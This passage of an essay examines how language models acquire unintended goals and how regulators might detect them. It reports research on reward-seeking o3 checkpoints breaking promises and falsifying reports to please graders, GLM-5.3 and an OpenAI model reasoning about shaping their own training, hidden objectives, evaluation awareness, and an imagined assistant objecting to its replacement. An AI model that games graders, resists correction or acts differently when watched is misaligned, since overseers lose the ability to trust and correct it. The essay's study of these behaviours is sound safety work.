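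Language models begin imitating people in pretraining, when they learn to predict text by writers who were trying to achieve something. Suppose a letter begins, "This is the third time I have written about my refund." To predict the next sentence well, the model has to recognize that the writer wants money, has already been polite, and may now threaten to go to a lawyer. The training algorithm only makes good predictions more likely, without specifying any goal about refunds, but predicting this letter well requires a fairly accurate model of how an annoyed customer presses a claim.

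Later a developer puts the model in a scaffold and describes it in the prompt as an assistant that recovers money for travellers. The model writes what such an assistant would plausibly write, first a courteous email and then a firmer one, and the scaffold sends them. The model's prediction of what someone with a goal would write thus becomes an action that serves the goal. If an email in the inbox mentions that the company will replace the assistant on Friday, an objection is a plausible continuation, because people in fiction and at work commonly object to being replaced.

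Drexler accepts this mechanism, which he calls the mimicry channel, but he thinks it is shallower than it looks. A pattern learned from text appears when the context prompts it, and developers can alter it, whereas hunger organises an animal's whole life. This seems right for imitation on its own, since the assistant that objects to being replaced would accept replacement if prompted differently. But an imitated goal can still do damage while it lasts if the scaffold has a payment card number and permission to send email.

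### Goals from reward

Bengio divides the second stage, reinforcement learning, into three kinds of practice. Models learn to reason at length on problems whose answers can be checked. They learn to complete tasks by using software and dealing with people. They also learn to behave in ways that human raters approve of, or that another model predicts they would approve of. In this third kind of practice, nobody writes the goal down. Raters reward what pleases them, which can include flattery, so the model may learn to flatter.

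This process could produce an unintended goal. Suppose a developer trains the ticket-buying system with an automatic checker that reads the confirmation page and gives a high score for a cheap ticket to the right city. The model attempts the same booking sixteen times, and the algorithm makes whatever it did in the better attempts more likely, including the reasoning it wrote along the way. In some attempts that reasoning was about what the traveller would like, and in others it was about what the checker would probably score highly. If both kinds of reasoning lead to the same ticket, they earn the same score and the algorithm strengthens both.

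Then suppose the checker has a flaw and counts a free 24-hour reservation as a purchase. Attempts aimed at passing the check now score better than attempts aimed at getting a seat on the plane, so the algorithm favours them. The resulting system partly pursues the checker's approval.

Even without a flaw, a model can learn the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead.

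Drexler replies that a reward only adjusts the model's parameters, and that a system trained to win a game has not learned to want to play often, or at all. Bengio agrees that the rewards stop when training ends, but says the system goes on behaving as if they were still coming. These claims are compatible, because a model may have no wish for another task and still, once it has one, do whatever it expects a grader to like.

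### Testing what a model is after

It is difficult to establish whether real models do this, because a model that serves its user and a model that serves its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believe. Their experiment in effect applied Hume's point that action needs both a belief and a desire. If that is right, changing a model's belief and watching how it acts should reveal its desire.

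The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership insists on finishing the task at all costs. None of the documents describes a model acting on this information, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers used documents rather than stating in the prompt what the grader rewards, because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

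The documents had to set two authorities against each other. In early trials with only one authority, the results were ambiguous. A model that the team had built to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must want to obey European law, and adopted the style. With the authorities in conflict, the team could measure the gap

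R(grader wants *f*, leadership wants the opposite) − R(leadership wants *f*, grader wants the opposite),

where R is how often the model does *f*. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The team mainly tested checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. The team ran this test roughly 300 times per condition.

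| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the model believed the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late version. The late version's higher rate of broken promises, 87%, was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so its behaviour changed mostly because it learned that the grader valued honesty. It kept its word 91% of the time when it thought that doing so scored well. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

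Højmark and colleagues also used choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of programming tasks, the models sided increasingly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their preferences among the other three changed comparatively little when the documents set any two of them against each other. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

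The team also tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests when Redwood Research, another safety organisation, trained them. After that training, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

The evidence for a trend during ordinary training comes from a single run of one family of models, on short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding with the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. But Højmark and colleagues had warned that the method needs a lot of tuning, and that a null result on a new model could mean either no reward-seeking or a poor set-up. For now, it is reasonable to conclude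 that reinforcement learning can produce a goal that nobody intended, and did so in at least one major system, but it has not been shown to do so every time.

### Why varied training may make it worse

More varied training may not cure the problem, even if it stops any single flawed checker from dominating. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing, greater variety favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

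Suppose a developer gives a model a million practice attempts. If the developer divides them evenly among ten kinds of task, the model gets 100,000 attempts to learn the particular skills each kind needs. With 100,000 kinds of task, it gets only ten attempts at each, which may be too few to learn anything specific. But the habit of asking what the grader will check is useful in every kind of task, so the model can practice it in all million attempts.

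In *Physics of RL*, a simplified mathematical model of the same process, reward-seeking reasoning can dominate by the end even if it is very rare at the start, provided there is enough extra variety. Offsetting each tenfold drop in how common the reasoning is at the start requires multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

A reader of that post objected that arithmetic also helps in many environments but isn't reward-seeking, and this objection seems strong to me. The discussion of *Physics of RL* includes the guess that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers hope for are equally general. Varied training should therefore strengthen honest competence as well as reward-seeking, and the argument includes no estimate of how much it strengthens one relative to the other.

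Pretraining largely determines how common a habit is when reinforcement learning starts, so the two routes are connected. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls one effect of this starting frequency "rich-get-richer". An algorithm can only reinforce what the model tries. A batch of sixteen attempts has less than a 2% chance of containing a habit that appears in one attempt in a thousand, but over an 80% chance of containing one that appears in one in ten. A model that has read a great deal about people gaming tests may start reinforcement learning with a rate of gaming closer to one in ten.

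Developers are moving toward this kind of training. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture on current methods, Lambert (2026) puts the number of environments at about a million and says that reinforcement learning now, on balance, uses more computing than pretraining.

### Models that reason about their own training

Bostrom argued that an agent has a reason to keep its final goals from changing, since it is more likely to achieve them later if it still has them. For a long time this was a prediction about hypothetical machines. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report behaviour resembling what Bostrom described in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In transcripts of routine tests, they noticed that the model occasionally reasoned about how its answers might affect later versions. For example,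 it considered that a bad action now could become more likely in future if training reinforced it, and took this into account when deciding what to do. They hadn't tried to provoke this reasoning, and it occurred in tests that never mentioned training.

In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it assumed its developers shared. The concern is that a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well throughout training so that training wouldn't change those goals. Their best guess is that the habit developed from reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about tests during reinforcement learning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained the model on a larger and more varied set of environments than it used for the model's predecessor. This fits the prediction about variety, although a single model can't confirm it.

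OpenAI then described the same pattern in one of its unreleased models, in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* (December 2026). The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes reasoned about the risk and went ahead anyway. In some cases it produced requests for its output to be left out of training or given a negative reward.

These are written thoughts, which may have little influence on what a model does. The OpenAI model acted on the consideration only sometimes. Bostrom described a fixed determination to preserve a goal, and this is weaker. But nobody at either company set out to build a system that takes an interest in its own future training.

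### Whether the preferences hang together

A model could have many small tendencies without having anything as definite as a goal. One way to look for something more is to test whether its preferences are coherent, for example whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tried to explain the choices by giving each outcome a single score. The scores fit the choices of larger models better, which the researchers took as a sign that value systems emerge as models grow.

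Critics doubt that such answers measure anything stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the values models appear to hold can shift with small changes in how a question is presented. A model forced to choose will also give an answer even if it has no preference. And a model that has tools and a task may not act as it said it would.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model score its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used those scores as its reward. Zhong did 60 runs, 30 with each of two ways of asking for the score. All the runs started from the same model and used the same 2,400 prompts in the same order, but they produced very different personas. Some versions claimed human-like feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another learned to declare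 that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong found most of them fairly self-consistent. This was a toy project, and a persona is very different from a goal, but small chance differences early in a run evidently can grow into a settled character that nobody chose.

Regulators may not need to settle the dispute over coherence. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to certain settings, so a model might seek a grader's approval when programming but not in ordinary conversation. Such a narrow tendency could look like incoherence in a broad survey of the model's preferences and still cause an accident in the setting where it occurs.

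### What the law would have to regulate

A ban that applied only to people who mean to give a machine goals would miss most of this. It would have allowed OpenAI's run, which was meant to make o3 more capable. Nothing suggests that anyone wanted a model that breaks promises to please a grader.

These experiments don't affect the case for a ban on felt desires, since none of them measures feeling. But Zhong's experiment suggests that anyone enforcing such a ban may not be able to rely on what a model says about its feelings. The untrained model always denied having feelings, while many of the trained versions claimed to have them, and many of those would say yes to almost any question.

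A ban on all goal-directed behaviour would apply whether or not anyone gave the machine its goals. But if a model acquired its goals without being given them, its builder may not know that it breaks the law until somebody tests it. And if Soares is even partly right, this version of the ban rules out any system that can complete a long project.

Goals that nobody assigned cause the most trouble for the ban on standing goals. That ban was meant to allow the ticket-buyer, but if the ticket-buyer runs on a reward-seeking model, it has a goal that no traveller set and that outlasts every trip. The ban could also forbid tendencies that people want. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) used 100 steps of reinforcement learning to make a small OpenAI model more truthful and more willing to accept correction. The improvement carried over to subjects outside the training and made the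 model harder to talk out of its good behaviour, though the method worked much less well on other models. A lasting disposition to tell the truth is also motivation that no user supplied, so lawmakers would have to specify which standing goals they object to.

Requiring human approval doesn't depend on knowing where a machine's goals come from, but reward-seeking still weakens it. Højmark and colleagues count anything that judges a model's output as a grader, including a monitor watching the model in use. A traveller who taps "approve" on a proposed trip is much like a grader. A model that has learned to satisfy graders may learn to write proposals that people approve, whether or not the trips are good.

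The remaining rule, against training that rewards effects on the world, is the only one of the five that acts on the process that produced the late o3 checkpoint. A company can also tell in advance whether it is using such a method, but it can't promise what goals will result. So I think a ban meant to prevent unintended goals has to govern training. This rule would still let models acquire goals by imitation, because pretraining on human text rewards only accurate prediction and would remain legal. It would also forbid the training that Samyani and Jozdien used to make a model more honest.

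## How can anyone tell whether a system has goals?

Training can leave a model with goals that nobody chose, so a regulator enforcing a ban would need a way to find them. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, which give different results even for ordinary machines. Five examples show the differences.

A thermostat, the simplest of these systems, turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. A chess program searches through possible moves and plays the one that looks most likely to win. A video site's recommender, trained to increase viewing time, picks the next video. A chat model answers one question, such as why bread rises, and stops. A user asks a coding agent in the evening to repair a program that fails its tests, and the agent works unsupervised until morning.

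### Predicting behaviour from goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system is goal-directed when assuming a goal best predicts its behaviour. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. We treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics and a system's materials, and the design stance, which predicts from what its makers built it to do. Someone playing against the chess program can't calculate the currents in its chip and has probably never seen its code, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett thought that if such predictions keep succeeding, there is no further question about whether the system really has goals.

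The stance works well for the coding agent too. If its first repair fails, we can expect it to try another, though we can't say which. The stance also helps with the recommender, since "it is trying to keep me watching" predicts the next video better than anything else most viewers know. For the thermostat, the stance adds almost nothing, because the rule about 20 degrees already predicts everything. The chat model is harder to judge from one answer. We could predict its paragraph about yeast by assuming it aims to help, or by asking what text would come next in a baking book.

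Dennett saw that the intentional stance could be used to attribute goals to things that have none. In his essay *True Believers* (1981), he imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern behaves exactly as we would expect if it had that belief and desire. He replied that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so describing it this way gains us nothing. This is sensible, but it means that whether a system has goals depends on what the observer already knows. The engineers who built a video recommender may predict its behaviour well without mentioning goals, while its viewers can't, and a court would have to decide whose predictions count.

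Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that links each input to an output, while an "agent" chooses whatever best serves some goal. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent) = G / (G + D),

where G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and D is its probability averaged over all the rules. If the goals give the behaviour a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the rules give it 1 in 99,000, the system is an agent with 99% probability.

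Their demonstration uses a triangle moving around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. A rule may depend only on the triangle's last move and what is directly in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. There are four possible goals, one for each balloon. Suppose the triangle turns left from one open square and right from another that looks identical, and each turn takes it closer to the red balloon. The goal of reaching that balloon explains this well, while no permitted rule does. If the triangle hugs the walls instead, a rule explains its behaviour much better than a goal. The calculation can also allow for rare changes of goal.

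On this approach, the thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. Complicated systems tend to count as agents. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, the part of a Go-playing program that proposes moves. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, which is far longer than "it wants to win". The recommender, the coding agent and the chess program would probably count as agents for the same reason. One answer from the chat model is too little behaviour to show whether it counts as one. The result also depends on which goals and rules the observer includes, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative.

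### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly, and so blocks the water, fails this test because it would not behave differently if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example against the approach of Orseau and colleagues. The rock blocks the water as well as anything designed for the purpose, so a test that only observes behaviour might wrongly conclude that the rock is trying to block the pipe.

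They illustrate the test with a mouse on a patch of ice. The mouse can go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and on the left otherwise. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. The experimenters then move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to find out. If the mouse starts going left, it was choosing its direction to get the cheese. The experimenters could instead leave the cheese usually on the right and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. A mouse that wants the cheese should then set off to the left.

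The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on in a cold room and makes the room colder. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The finished system would adapt to such a change only with more training, so they count the whole training process as the agent.

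This would give companies an odd defence, since a recommender that can't adapt by itself would not be an agent once training ended. But if a video site retrains its recommender every night on the day's viewing, the recommender and the retraining together do adapt. If viewers start leaving when they see videos with shouting faces on the cover, the retrained recommender will soon stop showing such videos. A ban based on this test would therefore have to cover the recommender and the retraining together. The chess program counts as an agent under this test if its search uses a description of the rules that someone can edit. If someone changes the rules so that the checkmated player wins, the program will start exposing its king.

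Language models blur the distinction between a finished system and its training, because they can adapt to what they read without any change to their weights. If the coding agent learns from an error message that a command it relied on now deletes files, and stops using it, it passes the test without retraining. An experimenter could test the chat model by adding to the question that the reader always does the opposite of what the answer recommends. A model that only describes how bread rises should give the same description, while one that is trying to get the reader to bake a good loaf has a reason to recommend the wrong oven temperature.

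Since this test looks for a response to consequences, it is much harder to pass by accident than one that only looks at a record of behaviour. It is also harder to run, because the tester has to be able to change the consequences and make sure the system learns of the change. That is easy with a mouse on three squares, but only the company could do it with a recommender serving a billion people.

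### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea and put a number on how much the assumption of a goal improves prediction. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a system with policy π (its probability of taking each action in each situation) and a goal U (a number for how good each outcome is), it is

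MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( ln π′(D | what the system observes) − ln(1/n<sub>D</sub>) ) ].

Here D is each decision the system makes, n<sub>D</sub> is the number of options at that decision, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The policies π′ are hypothetical ways of pursuing the goal, from hopeless to perfect. Each is as random as it can be while achieving its level of success, so that the measure includes no assumptions about the system beyond the goal and how well the system pursues it. The calculation scores how well each policy predicts the system's behaviour, takes the best score, and subtracts the score for pure guessing.

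With one decision and two options, one of which serves the goal, the formula becomes simple. If the system picks the goal-serving option with probability p, its score is

ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

If a mouse goes toward the cheese 90% of the time, the best imaginary pursuer does too, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.33. Guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.69. The difference is about 0.37.

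| How often the system picks the goal-serving option | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The last row is correct, though it looks like a mistake, because a mouse that never goes toward the cheese is as unlikely to be moving at random as one that always goes toward it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this result can give such systems a negative score.

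The score measures how much evidence a system's behaviour gives that it is pursuing a goal, so a simple machine can score highly by being reliable. A thermostat that makes one decision a minute and always picks the right one of two settings scores ln 2 per decision, or about 998 over a day. A chess program that always finds the single best of 30 moves scores about 136 over a 40-move game. The thermostat scores higher but is not the more dangerous machine. A law that banned every system above a certain score would cover heating controls before it covered a coding agent that makes mistakes.

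A more serious difficulty is that almost any behaviour gets a high score for some goal. If the chat model would write the same paragraph about yeast every time, and we allow the goal "write exactly this paragraph", the model gets a perfect score for that goal. The same is true of any system that behaves predictably, including Dennett's lectern. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by only allowing goals about chosen features of the world, excluding the system's own actions. For the coding agent, the feature might be whether the program works in the morning. They also mention that one could penalise complicated goals, which would count against a goal that merely transcribes the system's behaviour.

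An investigator who restricts the measure to certain features may leave out the relevant one and find nothing. For example, an investigator who scores the recommender only on viewing time won't discover that it also changes viewers' political tastes. Investigators can use the measure to search over many possible goals at once, which helps when they suspect that a system is steering people but don't know toward what. The measure can't detect a goal that involves something nobody recorded, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

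MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a simulated walker that had to cross a small, windy grid without falling off a cliff. As they made the walker's choices more random, its score fell toward zero. When they made the task easier by widening the target from one square to four, the score for the walker's true goal dropped, because more ways of behaving would now reach the target by luck. But the search over possible goals still produced a high score, because the walker always headed for the nearest target squares, and its behavior fit the goal of reaching only those. An inspector using this method could therefore attribute a narrower goal to a system than its designer gave it.

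Mathematically, if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. This would help a regulator, because inspectors may find signs of a long-term goal without waiting for the long term. But the practical obstacles are bigger. The calculation requires trying many different policies in the system's environment, which may be unmanageable for anything much larger than a small grid, and nobody can do it for everything a coding agent might affect overnight.

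### How hard a language model tries

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make the effort, and a score based on success alone mixes up the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate them by asking how much of its ability a model uses. Their measure is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

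In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about a tenth. The researchers first ask it to estimate the height of a single block, to see how accurate it can be. They then simulate the tower it would build if it measured every block that carefully. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated tower is 17 centimetres and the real one is 16.5, the model scores 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its real tower is as tall as its simulated one.

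Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter. They ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable trait. Newer models have since overtaken all of them, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

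The thermostat would get a perfect score again, because it always uses its one ability, and so would a chess program on its strongest setting. The recommender is harder to score because nobody can divide the job of keeping people watching into parts and test each one separately. The method suits the coding agent better, since a tester could check whether it looks for bugs as carefully at four in the morning as it does when finding one bug is its whole job. For the chat model, a tester could compare how well it checks a fact when asked with how well it checks its own answer about bread.

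But the measure covers only the goal in the prompt, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A model whose training rewarded short answers might take too few measurements because it is pursuing brevity, and so look lazy. This matters for a ban on standing goals because a low score can be the first sign of such a goal, though the score can't show what the goal is.

### Looking inside the model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to find its way to a goal square on grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They also tried to read information from the model's internal activity by training small separate networks called probes.

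One probe could reconstruct a rough map of the grid from that activity. It labelled about 70% of the squares correctly and, even on the largest grids, placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. Of the model's wrong moves, an average of 58% would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate internal map, which nobody could tell from its moves alone.

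Another probe was meant to read the model's plans. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time just before the model began to reason in writing and 66% of the time after the reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. At best, it got all of the first five moves right only about 7% of the time, though guessing would do so only about 0.1% of the time.

The model also sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and opened the door every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key on 17% of its trips, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A strict inspector might call this a second goal that no user set, but it could also be a habit that leads the model to misjudge how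 to reach its only goal. The results don't show which it is.

These probes can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. When the researchers altered the internal activity at the points where the probes had read the map, the model's choices didn't change. They could change its moves only by intervening in every layer of the network at once. They also knew what to look for because the prompt named the goal square, and finding a goal that nobody has named is much harder.

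*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. An inspector therefore probably needs much more access than a customer has. Even that may not be enough for an objective that developed by accident, which might leave fewer traces in the training data than the one the researchers planted.

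### Counting features instead

A regulator might prefer a list of features that an inspector can check off, and researchers have been making such lists for decades. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the idea of degrees of agency in AI to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who described a weak and a stronger notion of agency in 1995. The weak notion requires a system to be autonomous, deal with other agents, respond to its surroundings and take initiative toward goals, and the stronger one adds human-like properties such as beliefs and obligations. Even then, Wooldridge and Jennings complained that no single definition of the term had won acceptance. Newer lists overlap but still differ. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes one by the philosopher Leonard Dung that includes planning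 and intentionality, and another by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that leaves both out and adds the complexity of a system's goals and the generality of its abilities.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan et al., 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. They are underspecification (people tell the system what to achieve but not how), affecting the world directly with no person in between, goal-directedness, and long-term planning. The list is meant to help people anticipate harm, so it includes features that make a goal dangerous as well as the goal itself.

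LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, uses a shorter list. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that agency rests on three pillars: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the world to others and to favour behaviour that brings about the preferred ones. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is an agent to the extent that it has all three, and removing any one of them should greatly reduce the danger. A highly intelligent system with a goal but no way to act can't change anything, and one with no goal has no reason to use its abilities for any particular end.

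Fornasiere and colleagues define goal-directedness in an unusual way. They say a program that learns to sort images by estimating the probability of each label has no goal, because it just reflects its observations, but that it acquires a preference if its makers count mistakes about one label double. By that standard, a program that looks for tumours in scans becomes slightly goal-directed when a hospital has it treat a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm. The distinction is precise, but a ban that followed it literally would forbid this sensible precaution.

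The table sorts the five systems by both lists, and goal-directedness is on both. The entries are judgments, and an inspector could reasonably dispute several of them.

| System | Method left open | Direct effect on the world | Goal-directed | Plans ahead | Affordances | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes, in a minimal way | No | One switch | Almost none |
| Chess program | Yes, within the rules | No | Yes | Yes, within a game | Moves on a board | High, at chess only |
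| Recommender | Yes | Partly, if videos play automatically | Yes | Depends on its training | Choosing what people see | Narrow |
| Chat model, one question | A little | No, a person reads the answer | Depends on its training | Hardly | Text | High and broad |
| Coding agent overnight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for hours | Files, programs, perhaps the internet | High and broad |

Only the coding agent rates high on everything, which matches most people's sense of which system to worry about. The lists therefore handle the thermostat better than the formal scores do, but they do so by adding considerations other than goals, so a law based on them would no longer be a ban on motivation alone. The recommender is harder to judge because its only power is to choose what people see, but it does this for a great many people.

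### An objection from sociology

Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle, social scientists at the University of Warwick, think all this measuring rests on a mistake. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), a paper for the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and to machines, in particular social settings. A machine doesn't have agency by itself, so they say it makes no sense to claim that its agency is increasing. They criticise Chan and colleagues for talking this way.

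Timaite and Castelle draw their evidence from research on how people talk and interact. In some languages, such as Samoan, the grammar can show whether a speaker regards someone as the active party in an event, and speakers' choices vary with the situation. A study by the sociologist Fabian Anicker and a colleague found that some people treated a chatbot as an agent while others dealing with the same kind of system didn't. Timaite and Castelle conclude that researchers should study when people start to treat AI systems as agents. They also suspect that there is a motive for the usual talk of AI systems as agents, since companies may find it easier to blame the systems for harm if the public believes they act on their own.

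The worry about blame is well founded. A company whose coding agent deletes a customer's records would probably like to call this the agent's decision, but that would excuse the company only if the law allowed it. Chan and colleagues state that recognising agency in a system does not shift responsibility away from people. They use the word to emphasise that people don't fully control these systems, which is a reason to hold companies to a higher standard.

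Researchers can accept that attributions of agency depend on the observer and still measure agency. Speed also depends on the observer, since a passenger asleep on a train is moving relative to the platform but not relative to the seat. Once we specify the reference point, anyone can check the figure. To measure agency, Orseau and colleagues specify a list of goals and rules, and MacDermott and colleagues specify a set of outcomes. Two inspectors who use the same specification will get the same result, regardless of how they feel about the machine.

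An example from Chai and Railton also supports those who think agency can be measured. A sponge larva has barely the beginnings of a nervous system, but it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand in the current might happen to follow the same path. But the larva would respond to a new threat and the sand wouldn't, even if nobody was there to attribute anything to either. The objection does have some force against a single overall scale. Chai and Railton themselves prefer a profile of separate capacities, so they could say that the coding agent plans further ahead than the thermostat without saying that it has more agency overall. A lawmaker could also refer to specific capacities and avoid the word "agency".

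### Models that suspect a test

Most of these methods assume that a system behaves the same way under examination as it does elsewhere. The thermostat does, but a language model may notice that its task looks artificial and change its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

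Models don't always reveal such suspicions. Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor. Inspectors who search a model's answers for remarks about being tested will therefore miss most cases. The problem may grow. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

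In an obvious test, a reward-seeking coding agent may repair the program as honestly as one whose only goal is to make it work. MacDermott and colleagues' formula would then give both agents equally high scores for the goal "make the program work", and no number of similar tests would distinguish them.

If an agent behaves well only when it suspects a test, that is good evidence that it has a goal. It changes its behaviour when it expects its actions to have different consequences, which is what Kenton and colleagues look for. A researcher who can control whether a model believes it is being tested can therefore use this behaviour to check for goals. The experiment on o3 worked similarly, by changing what the model believed about its grader. But a model that recognises most tests may be hard to convince that it is doing real work.

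A model that suspects it is being tested may not be behaving better than usual. A cautious model might have the same suspicion during ordinary work and behave the same way there, in which case the tests would still be a fair guide. An inspector therefore needs to know how often the suspicion arises in real use and whether the model's behaviour changes when it does. That requires records of real jobs, which the developer and its customers hold and which may contain a lot of private code.

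## Where do actual proposals and bills draw the line?

No country appears to have a law against giving machines goals. Legislators and researchers have proposed several bans that would have some of the same effect, but they disagree about which feature should make a system illegal. Most of the bills base their bans on what a system can do, how far it acts alone or whether it can improve itself. The few that mention machines' goals would still allow machines to have them.

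For the purposes of a ban on motivation, every line proposed so far covers some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones.

### Texts that name ambition or objectives

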